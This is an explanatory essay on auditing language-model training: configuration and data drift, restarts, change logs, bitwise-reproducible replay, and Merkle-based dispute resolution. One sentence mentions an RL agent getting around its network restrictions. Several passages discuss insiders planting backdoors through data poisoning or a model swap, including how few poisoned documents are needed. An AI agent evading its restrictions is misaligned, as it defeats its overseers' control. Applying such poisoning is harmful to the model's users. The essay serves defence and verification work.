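Mismatched software often raises no error. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training before a long run. One of its checks compares the libraries in the image with the versions that the framework declares, because a library older than the code requires can silently change results. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three frameworks and five newly released models. In 32 of them, training would have continued with no error and a falling loss. This suggests that a falling loss is weak evidence that the right program ran. The 61 problems include bugs in the frameworks themselves, so the count doesn't measure how often runs depart from their plans.

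Upgrading the operating system can also change a run's results. In *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range*, Niimi (2026) studied how PyTorch multiplies large batches of matrices on Apple's GPUs. Under macOS 14, the operation stopped with an error if its output had more than 2^32 numbers, about 4.3 billion. After the same machine was upgraded to macOS 27, the operation finished but returned wrong values without a warning. Attention with 32 heads and 4,096 tokens per sequence crosses that limit when the batch grows from eight sequences to nine. In some cases the forward pass was correct and only the gradients were wrong.

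Large training clusters don't use Apple GPUs, and Niimi's tests gave correct results in all 2,530 runs on an NVIDIA A100. The Apple GPU errors still matter for replay because they were deterministic. Two Apple machines with different chips agreed on all 6,156 results, including the wrong ones. A verifier who repeated such a step on the trainer's setup would get identical bits and accept the wrong result. Detecting the error requires comparing the result with that of an independent implementation, as in the checks Wen and colleagues designed.

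### Settings at launch

A configuration file often supplies only the default settings. Launch scripts, environment variables and command-line options can override it, so an engineer can reduce the batch size to fit the available GPUs without changing the reviewed file. The record must therefore include the resolved configuration, meaning the values the program used after applying every override.

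Marin, a lab that develops its models in public, had to change its batch size when its hardware changed. It began training a 32-billion-parameter model on four groups of TPUs, Google's AI chips, with 8,192 sequences per batch. At step 18,500, when it had only three groups, it reduced the batch to 7,680, which is divisible by three. It returned to 8,192 at step 21,010, when it moved to an older generation of TPU. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the move also required a small change to gradient checkpointing, a technique that saves memory by recomputing some intermediate results.

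Settings can also change by accident. At about step 72,200, the Marin team added a filter that limits unusually large weight updates. The filter was then off by mistake for several thousand steps, between roughly 74,000 and 80,000, and the team thinks this may have made the model less stable. Comparing the resolved configuration before and after each restart is an easy way to look for such mistakes.

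### Same path, different files

A configuration usually identifies training data by its location, and the files there can change after the review or stay the same when they should have been updated. Marin's data for a late phase of training included a bundle of maths problems that contained test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. The team updated its preprocessing code to leave out the file with the test questions, but the run used a copy that the cluster had cached before the update. Someone who read the updated code would have concluded that the test questions were excluded.

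Oddly, the contamination lowered the model's GSM8K score. With the standard prompt format, the score was about 22 points below that of the weakest model in the comparison, apparently because the model had learned the questions in another format. The team discarded this phase and restarted it with different maths data. A mistake that raised the score by a few points might have gone unnoticed.

Files also disappear. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that a cluster's automatic deletion policy removed parts of the tokenized training data mid-project. The team could regenerate every dataset from its preparation script. Regenerated files match the originals only if the script, tokenizer and raw data are unchanged, so someone has to compare the hashes. The slides from Argonne National Laboratory warn about downloading web data again, since web pages change, and advise pinning the list of data files and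 the tokenizer as well as the code.

Even if every file stays the same, the proportions of the training data can drift. Near the end of training for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, some smaller datasets ran out, which moved the mixture away from its target. *Daedalus-150M* (2026), a report on a small language model, quantifies such drift. The developers had set a limit in advance of 10.0 percentage points for the sum of how far each source's share was from its target. When training resumed after an interruption, it read the data from the beginning again and used a snapshot that was 0.42 billion tokens smaller, which raised the total from 9.94 to 10.42.

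The drift probably had a negligible effect on the model, since no source was off by more than 0.24 points. But the developers had set a limit beforehand, so they could report a clear breach. If they had set only a target mixture, a reader would have had to decide afterwards whether the drift was acceptable.

### Restarts and erased branches

A restart is harmless if the run resumes in exactly the state it saved. Wen and colleagues test this by comparing, bit by bit, each GPU's state just after saving a checkpoint with its state after loading that checkpoint. When they load a model's original weights, they first fill every parameter with an invalid value, so that any parameter the loader skips is easy to spot.

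Sometimes the latest checkpoint is unusable. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model for which a saving error corrupted the checkpoint at step 3,009, so the developers started the next stage from step 2,909. The log for the first stage still contains the last hundred steps, but they had no effect on the released model.

Teams also deliberately return to an earlier checkpoint when the loss suddenly jumps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes restarts, which resume training from the latest checkpoint, from rollbacks, which resume from an earlier one. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, needed 40 rollbacks in 450,000 steps of pre-training, the longest of which went back 4,217 steps. In the first of its two phases, 184 of the 267 loss spikes were on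 branches that the team later discarded. Other runs were much more stable, and the 3.7-billion-parameter model had one rollback in about 1.1 million steps.

Near step 199,555, the large model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked again within a few steps. Training got past this point only after a rollback to step 196,000. Soon afterwards the run got stuck again and resumed more than forty times from step 200,500, until engineers went back to step 200,000.

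A history like this complicates replay because the log contains several versions of the same steps, and a new branch may write its own checkpoint at a step where an old branch already saved one. "Step 199,500" can then refer to more than one set of weights, so the record needs each checkpoint's hash and the hash of the checkpoint it came from. One of the six attempts avoided the spike, so a verifier whose hardware rounds slightly differently might get a spike where the accepted record has none. Reproducible runs need such records too, since even OPEN-1B, whose steps outsiders can repeat bit for bit, had restarts and skipped steps.

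### Hardware that makes mistakes silently

Engineers restart a run when they notice a fault, but a defective processor can also return a wrong result without reporting an error. This is called silent data corruption. Niimi cites two 2021 studies, by Dixit and colleagues and by Hochschild and colleagues, that found such errors in large fleets of computers. The errors affected individual machines and were often intermittent. The studies are good evidence that the problem exists, but error rates from general-purpose fleets may not apply to GPUs in a training cluster.

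At each training step the GPUs add up their gradients, so one wrong number from one chip can enter every copy of the model. Deterministic training makes such errors easier to find, because engineers can repeat a step on other machines of the same type and treat any mismatch as a sign of a fault. They therefore have a reason to want determinism even if nobody reviews their pipeline.

An intermittent error may not recur when the same machine repeats the step. The replay then gives the correct result, while the recorded weights contain the error. By Liu and Sharma's definition the step is invalid, even though the trainer was honest.

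### Rules and improvised changes

Many changes during a run are deliberate. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, an early large language model with a public logbook. The run used 992 GPUs and, because of hardware failures, needed at least 35 manual restarts in two months, plus an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. During the run it also lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3, tried a simpler optimizer then returned to the original, and moved to a newer version of Megatron, the library that split the model across GPUs. A reviewer of the original plan would have approved a different learning-rate schedule and library version from the ones that produced the final weights.

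Practice was not much more orderly when Marin trained its 32-billion-parameter model. The team even changed the architecture during training. By step 80,000, it could no longer control the loss spikes. It rebuilt the optimizer state and then tried a different optimizer, but the spikes returned. Finally it added QK-Norm, which the team says in its Marin report it had been "too proud, too foolish to try" before. QK-Norm rescales the query and key vectors in attention. The team continued training from the existing weights, and the spikes disappeared.

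*K2-Horizon* distinguishes automatic restarts from interventions, which it defines as deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code. Its loss monitor, for example, follows a rule. Every 30 minutes, it reads the losses from the last 35 minutes and triggers a rollback if ten consecutive steps all have a loss above 0.97 and at least one of them is above 1.2. Training then resumes from the last regular checkpoint at or before the first of these steps.

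Before the run, reviewers can examine what triggers a rule like this, what it changes and whether someone could misuse it. Afterwards, a verifier can apply the rule to the logged losses to check that every rollback was due and that none is missing. The rule is part of the pipeline, like the learning-rate schedule. Reviewers can't examine an improvised change before the run, because it doesn't exist yet. Marin's general method was to start training and make changes as evidence came in. A reviewer could approve that method, but wouldn't know which update function the run would use.

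Rules can also go out of date. The K2 monitor uses fixed loss values, which engineers have to adjust if the normal loss changes. In the second phase of the large model's training, which used different data, the average loss fell from 1.10 to 0.98, so a threshold of 0.97 would have been below the normal loss. If engineers choose new thresholds during the run, they are improvising again, so it is better for the approved rule to include a method for calculating them.

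Reviewers can easily approve some kinds of discretion in advance. The K2 team lets the monitor keep resuming from the same checkpoint so that repeated failures alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back. The code, data and settings stay the same whichever checkpoint the engineer chooses, so this is a much smaller decision than replacing part of the architecture.

Forbidding improvised changes altogether would be unreasonable, since that would probably have ended the Marin run at step 80,000. A team can instead stop the run, have reviewers approve an amendment, and continue under the amended pipeline. The final checkpoint's approval then consists of the original approval and all the amendments.

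Written rules also reduce the number of changes that people have to read. *No Second Run* (2026) describes two pilot runs and a main run within three months, and revisions to the data and training recipe during that time. AI agents and researchers recorded more changes to settings, data mixtures and infrastructure than any team could read unaided. If software can confirm that most of these changes follow an approved rule, reviewers can concentrate on the exceptions.

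### Training data generated during the run

In pre-training, the batches can all exist before the run starts. This is true even of text written by other models, such as the roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data in K2-Horizon's pre-training, because a manifest can list the hashes of the finished files. In reinforcement learning, the run creates its own training data. One way to write this is

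d_t = G(θ_t, q_t, e_t, ξ_t)

- d_t is the batch for step t, and G is the procedure that generates it.
- θ_t stands for the current weights, which write the answers.
- q_t is the set of tasks or prompts.
- e_t is everything that comes back from outside the model, such as search results, program output and scores.
- ξ_t stands for the random draws used to choose each token.

A manifest written before the run can fix the tasks and, with a suitable random number generator, the random draws. If the sampling and training software is bitwise reproducible, the weights follow from the earlier steps, but the manifest still doesn't fix the outside responses e_t.

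Training can depend on many responses from systems outside the model. For its largest model, the K2 team trained separate versions for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while recognising when not to answer. The model acts in an environment such as a sandbox (an isolated computer), a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier program scores the result. Search results change from day to day. A busy server may fail to respond in time, which changes what the model does next. If another company's model does the scoring, that company may update it during the run. If the new version gives slightly higher scores to long answers, training will then favour longer answers, even though the approved code, tasks and settings have not changed. An agent that gets around its network restrictions can also bring in text from an unapproved outside service.

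Differences also feed back into the data. A changed search result leads to a different update, and the updated model writes different answers, which become the next training data. In pre-training, by contrast, a small change in the weights doesn't affect which documents come next.

Developers can reduce the problem by using saved copies of web pages and scoring models they run themselves. For anything live, they have to record the full responses and scores. A verifier can then check that each update follows from the recorded batch, though this doesn't show that the search engine returned the recorded text.

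Banerjee and Aarne also recommend recording which model generated each synthetic example. They cite experiments on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait. This happens only if both models come from the same base model, so text from a model that shares a base with the one being trained deserves particular attention.

### From the last step to the released checkpoint

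The released checkpoint may not be the last one. The released 120-billion-parameter model in *Reversible Foundations* is the checkpoint from step 5,161, although its log continues to step 5,184. If a team picks the checkpoint with the best test scores, that choice is also part of how it made the model, and reviewers can approve the selection rule beforehand.

Some released weights never existed during training. For all but the smallest K2 model, the team kept the learning rate constant during pre-training and averaged the final checkpoints afterwards, in place of the usual gradual reduction. With m checkpoints, a plain average is

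θ_avg = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_m) / m

where θ_1 to θ_m are the weights of the chosen checkpoints. No training step produces θ_avg, so a verifier who checks every step will still not find it. The team later merged the separately trained versions of its largest model into one, which took a few minutes, and then trained the result further. Between the two phases of pre-training, it also kept the weights but discarded the optimizer state. The history of such a model is a set of branches that split and join, and the record has to include the inputs and the formula for each join.

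Conversion to another file format can introduce further changes. The software that converted Apertus checkpoints for evaluation silently dropped a setting for position embeddings, which encode where each token is in the text. The converted models performed worse than the originals, and this error caused some of the apparent decline in performance during training. Wen and colleagues test conversion by training for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should leave the weights unchanged, then exporting the model. The exported weights must match the original checkpoint exactly.

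### A worked manifest and change log

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a record of training should contain: the data and sampling rules, the code and configuration, the software environment, the hyperparameters and seeds, the accelerator type and driver, and the start and end times with hashes of the log and the output. This is a sensible starting point, although the paper proposes it without testing it. The list has no separate entry for interventions, so a reviewer would have to look for them in the log.

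Banerjee and Aarne consider recording the weights, gradients, optimizer state and data batch for every step, but warn that storage would be a major obstacle. For the largest K2 model, the weights alone take about 1.5 terabytes at 32-bit precision, so saving them at each of the 450,000 pre-training steps would take about 680 petabytes. A 32-byte hash for each step would take only 14 megabytes, but nobody can restart training from a hash. A practical record therefore combines frequent hashes with occasional full checkpoints.

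The bank from the earlier example fine-tunes a customer-service model and wants to exclude complaint letters. Its data consist of 384,000 conversations in 40 files of 9,600 each. A batch has 64 conversations, so one pass takes 6,000 steps, or 150 per file. The run saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. The short codes in the tables stand for full hashes, and the letters a, b and c identify the branches of the run.

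| Field | Approved before the run | Recorded from the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Commit 7c1e | Commit 7c1e, with no uncommitted changes |
| Software image | Image b40d, with matching builds from two independent parties | Image b40d on every machine at each start |
| Hardware and driver | Eight GPUs of one model, one driver version | GPU, driver and compiled-kernel hash for each machine at each start |
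| Configuration | File 19af | Resolved configuration e52c; the only override is the log directory |
| Initial weights | Base model a9d0 | a9d0, checked after loading |
| Data | Manifest 1, with the hashes of 40 files | Hash of each file when the loader opened it; manifest 2 from step 2,001 |
| Data order | Files in numerical order, each shuffled with seed 11 | Conversation numbers in every batch |
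| Length | One pass, expected to take 6,000 steps | 5,995 steps |
| Rule A | After a hardware fault, resume from the latest checkpoint | Used once |
| Rule B | Before any other change, stop until two reviewers approve it | Used once |
| Output | Last checkpoint, converted to 8-bit precision | Checkpoint d15b, conversion code 60be, served file f802 |

The change log then covers two restarts, one of which applies a data fix:

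| Event | Authority | Resumed from | Change | Discarded steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training starts | Original approval | Base model a9d0 | None | None |
| A GPU fails at step 1,240 | Rule A, automatic | Branch a, step 1,000, checkpoint 3f77 | One machine replaced; branch b begins | 1,001–1,240 of branch a |
| At step 3,120, an engineer finds 312 complaint letters in file 17 | Rule B; two named reviewers approve manifest 2 | Branch b, step 2,000, checkpoint 88c4 | Letters removed, other conversations kept in order; branch c begins | 2,001–3,120 of branch b |
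| Data run out at step 5,995 | Original approval | Not applicable | Checkpoint d15b saved and converted | None |

Someone had labelled the letters as chat transcripts, so they were in the approved file from the beginning. The hash check passed, and the run followed the approved plan. The fix therefore changes the plan itself, so it needs new approval. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person to authorise changes to a dataset and logging every transformation of the data. Here the log should also include the search that found the letters, so reviewers can judge whether the other 39 files might contain more.

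File 17 supplies the data for steps 2,401 to 2,550, so the checkpoint at step 2,500 had already been trained on some of the letters, and the engineer had to go back to step 2,000. Removing 312 conversations moves all later ones forward by almost five batches, so nearly every batch from then on differs from the original plan. The run ends five steps early with eight conversations left over. If the learning rate was supposed to reach zero at step 6,000, the amendment also has to specify whether to shorten the schedule.

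Two checkpoints now exist for step 2,500, so a script that looks for "step 2,500" could load either. Only the one on branch b was trained on complaint letters. To check the released model, a reviewer follows the hashes back from d15b through 88c4 and 3f77 to the base model, confirms that each branch started with the saved optimizer state and data position, and searches the batch lists along that path for the 312 conversation numbers.

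## The case for exact replay

The bank's manifest and change log let a reviewer trace the released model back to the base model, but the bank wrote every entry itself. An insider who trained on the complaint letters could log and hash a clean batch list instead. Advocates of exact replay want a verifier to be able to catch this by repeating the step from its recorded inputs. With bitwise reproducible software, repeating the step from an accurate record always reproduces the recorded weights bit for bit. Any difference therefore shows that the approved code and the recorded inputs did not produce those weights, so the verifier does not have to judge how large a difference is acceptable.

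### From reproducible builds to model audits

Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a program to supply its source code. Hatta points out that this helps users only if the program was built from that source, which they can check by compiling it. Trained models have no equivalent check. The most demanding tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework covers 17 components, including raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and logs, but a developer can release all of them and still leave others unable to rebuild the same weights. Since nobody can audit a very large model by reading its weights, Hatta concludes that the only remaining audit is to check whether the claimed inputs produce the claimed output.

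Exact replay requires a complete, machine-readable list of inputs, including the exact training corpus. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires only enough information to build a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data. A verifier could not use similar data for replay, because it would give different weights. Few users would retrain a model themselves, so Hatta wants independent organisations to rebuild models and publish the hashes, as testers already do for Debian's software packages.

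Hatta calls exact reproduction of large models a tractable engineering problem, but much of the evidence comes from running models, which is easier than training them. For training, Hatta cites a 2022 study in which Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models. OPEN-1B, which Gensyn released three months after Hatta's paper, is much better evidence for language models.

Banerjee and Aarne reach a similar position from a security perspective. They call deterministic, replicable runs that outsiders can audit a promising way to verify a model's integrity during training. One attack that worries them is a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. If the swap happens partway through a run, replaying that step from the legitimate weights would not produce the poisoned ones. Banerjee and Aarne call for research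 on this approach but don't propose a particular replay method.

Donaghy and colleagues reject approximate checks because they could miss a backdoor planted with only a few training examples. The amount of data involved supports their argument. Banerjee and Aarne put the average length of the 250 malicious documents in the poisoning experiment at 1,150 tokens, or about 290,000 tokens in total. For most of its run OPEN-1B used 4.7 million tokens per step, so the documents would have filled about 6% of a single batch. A backdoor learned in one step might not survive the rest of training, but an attacker could instead spread the documents over many steps so that each update changed very little.

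### How OPEN-1B fixes the arithmetic

OPEN-1B relies on RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations. Wherever machines might calculate something differently, the library makes them all follow the same convention. If one type of machine cannot follow a convention, the others have to match what it does.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe how RepOps multiplies matrices. When it multiplies A by B, it always adds the terms for row i and column j of the result in the same sequence:

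C_ij = ((A_i1 B_1j + A_i2 B_2j) + A_i3 B_3j) + …

The library therefore cannot split one long sum across idle cores, which is part of why OPEN-1B trained about five times slower than an optimised version would have.

Integer addition avoids the problem because it doesn't round, so the order of the terms makes no difference as long as the total fits. Most matrix multiplications in OPEN-1B's attention and feed-forward layers use 8-bit integers and add up the products as 32-bit integers. The longest of these sums in the forward pass has 5,632 terms, each no larger than 128 × 128, so the total is at most about 92 million, well below the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion. Donaghy and colleagues chose 8-bit training mainly for speed, since reproducible 16-bit kernels took about 1.6 times as long.

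OPEN-1B applies the same idea to the query gradients in attention, where many cores have to add to one shared total. It keeps these totals as 64-bit fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale.

The remaining conventions are simpler:

- RepOps never fuses a multiplication with an addition, so every machine rounds twice.
- RepOps replaces subnormal numbers with zero on every machine, as Apple's GPUs already do.
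- Random numbers, which RepOps computes from the seed and position, affect only the initial weights and the order of the data, because the model uses no dropout.
- To average gradients, every machine multiplies by the same stored reciprocal. An ordinary processor would divide by 6 and round once, while NVIDIA's software would multiply by a rounded value of 1/6, and the last bit could differ.

### One order for the data

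A replay also has to use the same text in the same order. OPEN-1B's data loader sets the order for the whole run with three kinds of random-number generator. One chooses which source (web pages, educational pages, code or mathematics) supplies the next document, another shuffles the files within each source, and the third shuffles the documents within each file. All three start from the training seed, and the last two also use a hash of the source's name. Donaghy and colleagues compute that hash with SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash function can give a different value for the same name each time a program starts.

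The loader joins the chosen documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. The model reads the first 4,096 and predicts each following token. If there are R GPUs, numbered from 0, GPU r takes every window m for which

m mod R = r

With 48 GPUs, GPU 0 takes windows 0, 48, 96 and so on. With 24 GPUs, it also takes windows 24, 72 and so on, but each training step still uses the same set of windows. To resume after an interruption, the loader needs only a small record of how many documents it has taken from each source, how many passes it has made through each, the state of the generator that chooses sources, and the tokens left over from the last window.

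### Replaying a cluster's step on one device

OPEN-1B was trained on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, in six machines with eight GPUs each. For most of the run, each GPU processed six micro-batches of four windows per step, or 1,152 windows in total. The GPUs then added up their gradients. The order of addition in NVIDIA's communication library depends on the cluster, so the library can't reproduce that order on a single device. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on one device, the result agreed with the library's to about 1 part in 10^11 but was not identical.

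They therefore wrote their own collective operations. Within each machine, the GPUs first exchange pieces of their gradients without doing any arithmetic. Each GPU then has all eight contributions to its own part of the gradient, and it adds them in order of GPU number. Across machines, the sums combine in pairs. With g_1 to g_6 for the gradients of the six machines, the total is

((g_1 + g_2) + (g_3 + g_4)) + (g_5 + g_6)

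A single device can follow this order by playing the part of each GPU in turn:

1. It loads the weights and optimizer state from before the step.
2. It computes the gradients for GPU 0's six micro-batches and adds them up.
3. It does the same for GPUs 1 to 7, adding each result to a running total, and then averages the total for that machine.
4. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines their results in the pairs above.
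5. It averages the final total, applies the optimizer, and hashes the new state.

The device needs only a few partial gradients at a time, and it can store on disk any that are not yet ready to be combined. The verifier has to know the original machine layout because it determines the order in which gradients are combined, though not the order of the data. If the number of machines changed during the run, the verifier would therefore need a record of each change.

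The cluster hashed its batches, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step so that the verifier could compare them with a replay. Gensyn also released a full checkpoint every 100 steps. If the replay of every step matches, and each step starts from the state that the previous one produced, the final weights must follow from the initial weights and the published data. The run's single final hash commits Gensyn to a claim about how the model was trained, but the verifier has to replay the steps to test that claim. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that the final hash proves that they trained the model as declared.

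### The released run

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Training took 27.8 days, spread over 29.5 days because engineering problems interrupted it. The run has seven segments. Each new one started from the latest checkpoint and repeated some of the previous segment's steps, and the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that the restart was exact. This comparison is a good test of determinism on one cluster, but it is weaker evidence that different types of hardware produce the same results, which an auditor with a laptop depends on.

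The run also skipped ten optimizer steps under a written rule: the software skips five steps if the size of the gradient exceeds 5. This happened at step 1,782, where the gradient reached 5.78, and at step 43,737, where it reached 6.88. A verifier who replays the run can check that the software applied the rule both times.

Training did not skip step 247, even though it had the largest gradient of the run, 7.06. The rule presumably did not apply early in training, while the learning rate was still rising, and the released code should show whether this is right. A reviewer who had read only the description of the rule would have expected five more skipped steps. Replay runs the code itself, so it can expose such gaps between a pipeline and its documentation.

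### How much work an audit takes

The median step in the main stage took 28.0 seconds on 48 GPUs, so repeating it takes

28.0 × 48 = 1,344 GPU-seconds

or about 22 minutes on one H100 at the original speed. Near the end of the run the batch was twice as large and the median step took 47.1 seconds. The whole run took 27.8 × 24 × 48, or about 32,000 GPU-hours.

| What the auditor repeats | Time on one H100 at the original speed |
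| --- | --- |
| One main-stage step | 22 minutes |
| One late-stage step | 38 minutes |
| 100 main-stage steps, from one checkpoint to the next | 37 hours |
| The whole run | About 3.7 years |

The figures include the cluster's time for hashing and communication between machines. One eight-GPU machine without hashing processed 42,100 tokens per second, which would bring a main-stage step down to about 15 minutes on a single H100.

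Checking an arbitrary step can take far more work than running that step. To check step 12,350, an auditor needs the weights after step 12,349, but the nearest earlier checkpoint is from step 12,300. The auditor has to compute the 49 steps in between, or get the weights from someone else and confirm that their hash matches the published one.

Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the work among many auditors. The checkpoints split the run into 810 intervals, so 810 auditors could each check one in about 40 hours on an H100. If one of them reports a mismatch, anyone can check the report by repeating the step. A false report of a match is harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to repeat a step that passed. An organisation relying on a collective audit should therefore have several unrelated auditors check each interval.

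### Logging how the trainer rounded

An auditor can sometimes reproduce a trainer's results bit for bit without requiring every machine to add numbers in the same order. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer logs some of its rounding decisions so that an auditor with a different GPU can copy them.

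The trainer and the auditor both calculate each operation, such as one layer of the network, in 64-bit arithmetic and then round the result to 32 bits. Different reduction orders usually change only the last few of the 64 bits, which the rounding removes. But sometimes the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose they round to whole numbers, and the trainer gets 2.4999 where the auditor gets 2.5001. They would round to 2 and 3, and their models would diverge from then on. If the trainer logs that it rounded down, the auditor can round down as well, and both get 2.

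Copying every rounding decision would create new errors. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, ordinary rounding gives both of them 3. But the trainer rounded down to reach 3, and an auditor who also rounded down would get 2. The trainer therefore logs a decision only when its result is far enough from the rounded value. Srivastava and colleagues found that a threshold just above a quarter of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers worked for common neural network operations.

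This method reproduced training exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. The models were ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and a 117-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2.

Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at Gensyn, object that nothing guarantees that the differences will stay within the extra bits. If two GPUs differ by more than the threshold allows, the log can no longer keep their results identical. The method also needs higher precision than the model itself, while developers have moved to lower precision to save memory and time. The logs are also large, at 18 megabytes per step for GPT-2. Arun and colleagues describe that model as having 1.5 billion parameters, but Srivastava and colleagues used the much smaller version, so a model of OPEN-1B's size would probably need far larger logs. Even at 18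 megabytes per step, a run as long as OPEN-1B's would produce about 1.5 terabytes.

When Arun and colleagues made these objections, their library supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. Its advantage at lower precision was still a prediction, which OPEN-1B has since confirmed with 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic on 48 GPUs.

### Finding the first disputed step

If an auditor repeats a whole run and gets different final weights, the trainer may reply that the auditor made the mistake. A third party then has to decide who is right, preferably without running the training a third time. To settle such disputes, Srivastava and colleagues adapt a method that Teutsch and Reitwießner devised for blockchains. It involves four parties: a client who ordered the model, the trainer, an auditor with enough hardware to repeat the training, and a judge who can perform only a small computation.

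The trainer and the auditor each hash their states at the same points in the run and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the two roots match, so do all the states. If the roots differ, the parties compare the hashes of the left halves of their trees, which cover the earlier steps. The first difference is in the right half if these hashes match, and in the left half otherwise. The parties divide that half again and continue until they reach a single step where they agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.

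Each round halves the number of possible steps. For OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, the number falls to 40,479, then 20,240, and eventually to 1. Since

2^16 = 65,536 < 80,957 < 131,072 = 2^17

the search takes at most 17 rounds. The judge then needs to repeat only one step to see whose result is right. A trainer who refuses to supply a hash within a set time fails the audit, since otherwise a dishonest trainer could simply stop answering.

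The search saves the judge work, but the auditor still has to repeat the training to get hashes to compare. The search also requires exact reproduction. If the parties' hardware rounded differently, the search would find the first step with a rounding difference, probably the first step of the run.

### From one step to one operation

A single training step of a large model may be too much for the judge to recompute. Verde, Arun and colleagues' method, narrows the dispute to one operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication. A client gives the same training job to two or more companies, trusting none of them, and the judge, who may be the client, settles any disagreement. The judge is certain to accept an honest company's result if at least one company is honest, but will accept a wrong result if all of them are dishonest.

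Hashing the state after every step can be slow. On a computer with an Apple M3 chip, the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds. Verde's trainers therefore save and hash only N checkpoints, spread evenly over the run. When two trainers disagree, each sends the referee its whole list of hashes. They then repeat the interval where the lists first differ, this time saving N checkpoints within it, and continue until the interval is a single step. The extra training adds up to

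1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

of the original run. With N = 20 this is about 5%, and with N = 100 about 1%, but storing 100 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model takes several terabytes. A run of 80,957 steps would need four rounds with N = 20 and three with N = 100, compared with up to 17 for binary search.

Next, the trainers describe the disputed step as a graph of operations covering the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer. Each operation has a record with its type, the operations it connects to, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The hash that a trainer gave earlier for the step is the root of a Merkle tree of these records, so the trainer can't change its account of the step once the referee starts asking about details. The referee looks for the first operation whose records differ, and the next move depends on the difference:

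- If the trainers disagree about the type of operation or its connections, the referee checks the model's specification.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source. An input from the starting checkpoint needs a Merkle proof that the value really was in that checkpoint. An input from an earlier operation has to match an output that both trainers have already agreed on.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee gets the inputs and performs the operation.

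In the bank's case, if a trainer had slipped complaint letters into a batch, its computation would differ from an honest trainer's where the batch enters the graph. The referee could settle the dispute by checking the batch against the approved data, without doing any training.

Arun and colleagues estimate that one operation takes the referee about a hundredth of the computation and communication of a full step. The referee can also divide a large operation, for example by treating a matrix multiplication as many multiplications of a matrix by a single column. However, Verde at least doubles the computation needed for training because two companies each have to do all of it. Arun and colleagues compare this with cryptographic proofs of correct training, which need no second run but take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training.

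Verde is less useful for a released run like OPEN-1B, because anyone who finds a mismatch can publish the step number and others can repeat that step. It would be more useful for a model so large that few people could repeat even one step.

### Objections and replies

Donaghy and colleagues released the training code, the data and the audit tool, but they call RepOps a proprietary library. The trainer and the auditor both use RepOps, so a match shows that the library gives the same answer twice, but not whether the answer is correct. During development, Gensyn's 8-bit attention kernel returned zero for the query gradients, and a replay with the same kernel would have returned the same zeros.

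An auditor could repeat a few steps with ordinary software and look for large differences, but would again have to judge how much difference to tolerate. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same batches with PyTorch in 16-bit arithmetic. The two losses slowly drifted about 0.2 apart, with a final loss of about 2.6. They attribute the difference to 8-bit arithmetic, which is plausible, but a gap that wide could also hide a small error in the library. It would be better to publish a specification from which an independent team could write a second library. If the two libraries gave the same bits, any error would have to be in both, or in the specification.

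Another objection is that the released audit covers only pre-training. Most models in use go through later stages, often including reinforcement learning, and an insider could plant a backdoor during these stages. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet the data for them less carefully, because most of it comes from private sources. Hatta would reply that reproducible reinforcement learning is already possible, since the developers of SGLang, a system for running language models, have demonstrated it with a project called slime. But a verifier would still need records of anything that came from outside the model, such as search results.

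Steps that nobody replays also remain unverified. Exact hashes make each check conclusive, but a match at step 12,301 is no evidence about the data in step 12,350. A poisoning attack can fit in a single batch, so an auditor who replays 99% of the steps may still miss it. Donaghy and colleagues rely on volunteers to cover the rest, and the published data and checkpoints let anyone check any step, even years after the release. But volunteers may never cover the whole run, so the claim that it is fully auditable doesn't mean that anyone has fully audited it.

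It is also uncertain how well the approach would work for much larger models. A full OPEN-1B checkpoint takes up only about 16 gigabytes, so one device can replay a step. The weights alone of the largest K2-Horizon model take up nearly a hundred times as much space, so a verifier would need a cluster. OPEN-1B used only data parallelism, so it did not have to fix the order of the sums that tensor parallelism splits within each layer. Zhang and colleagues' kernels suggest fixing that order is possible, at least on the same type of GPU.

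A developer that keeps its data and weights private could still let a few auditors replay training steps on its premises and publish only the hashes, but outsiders would have to trust those auditors.

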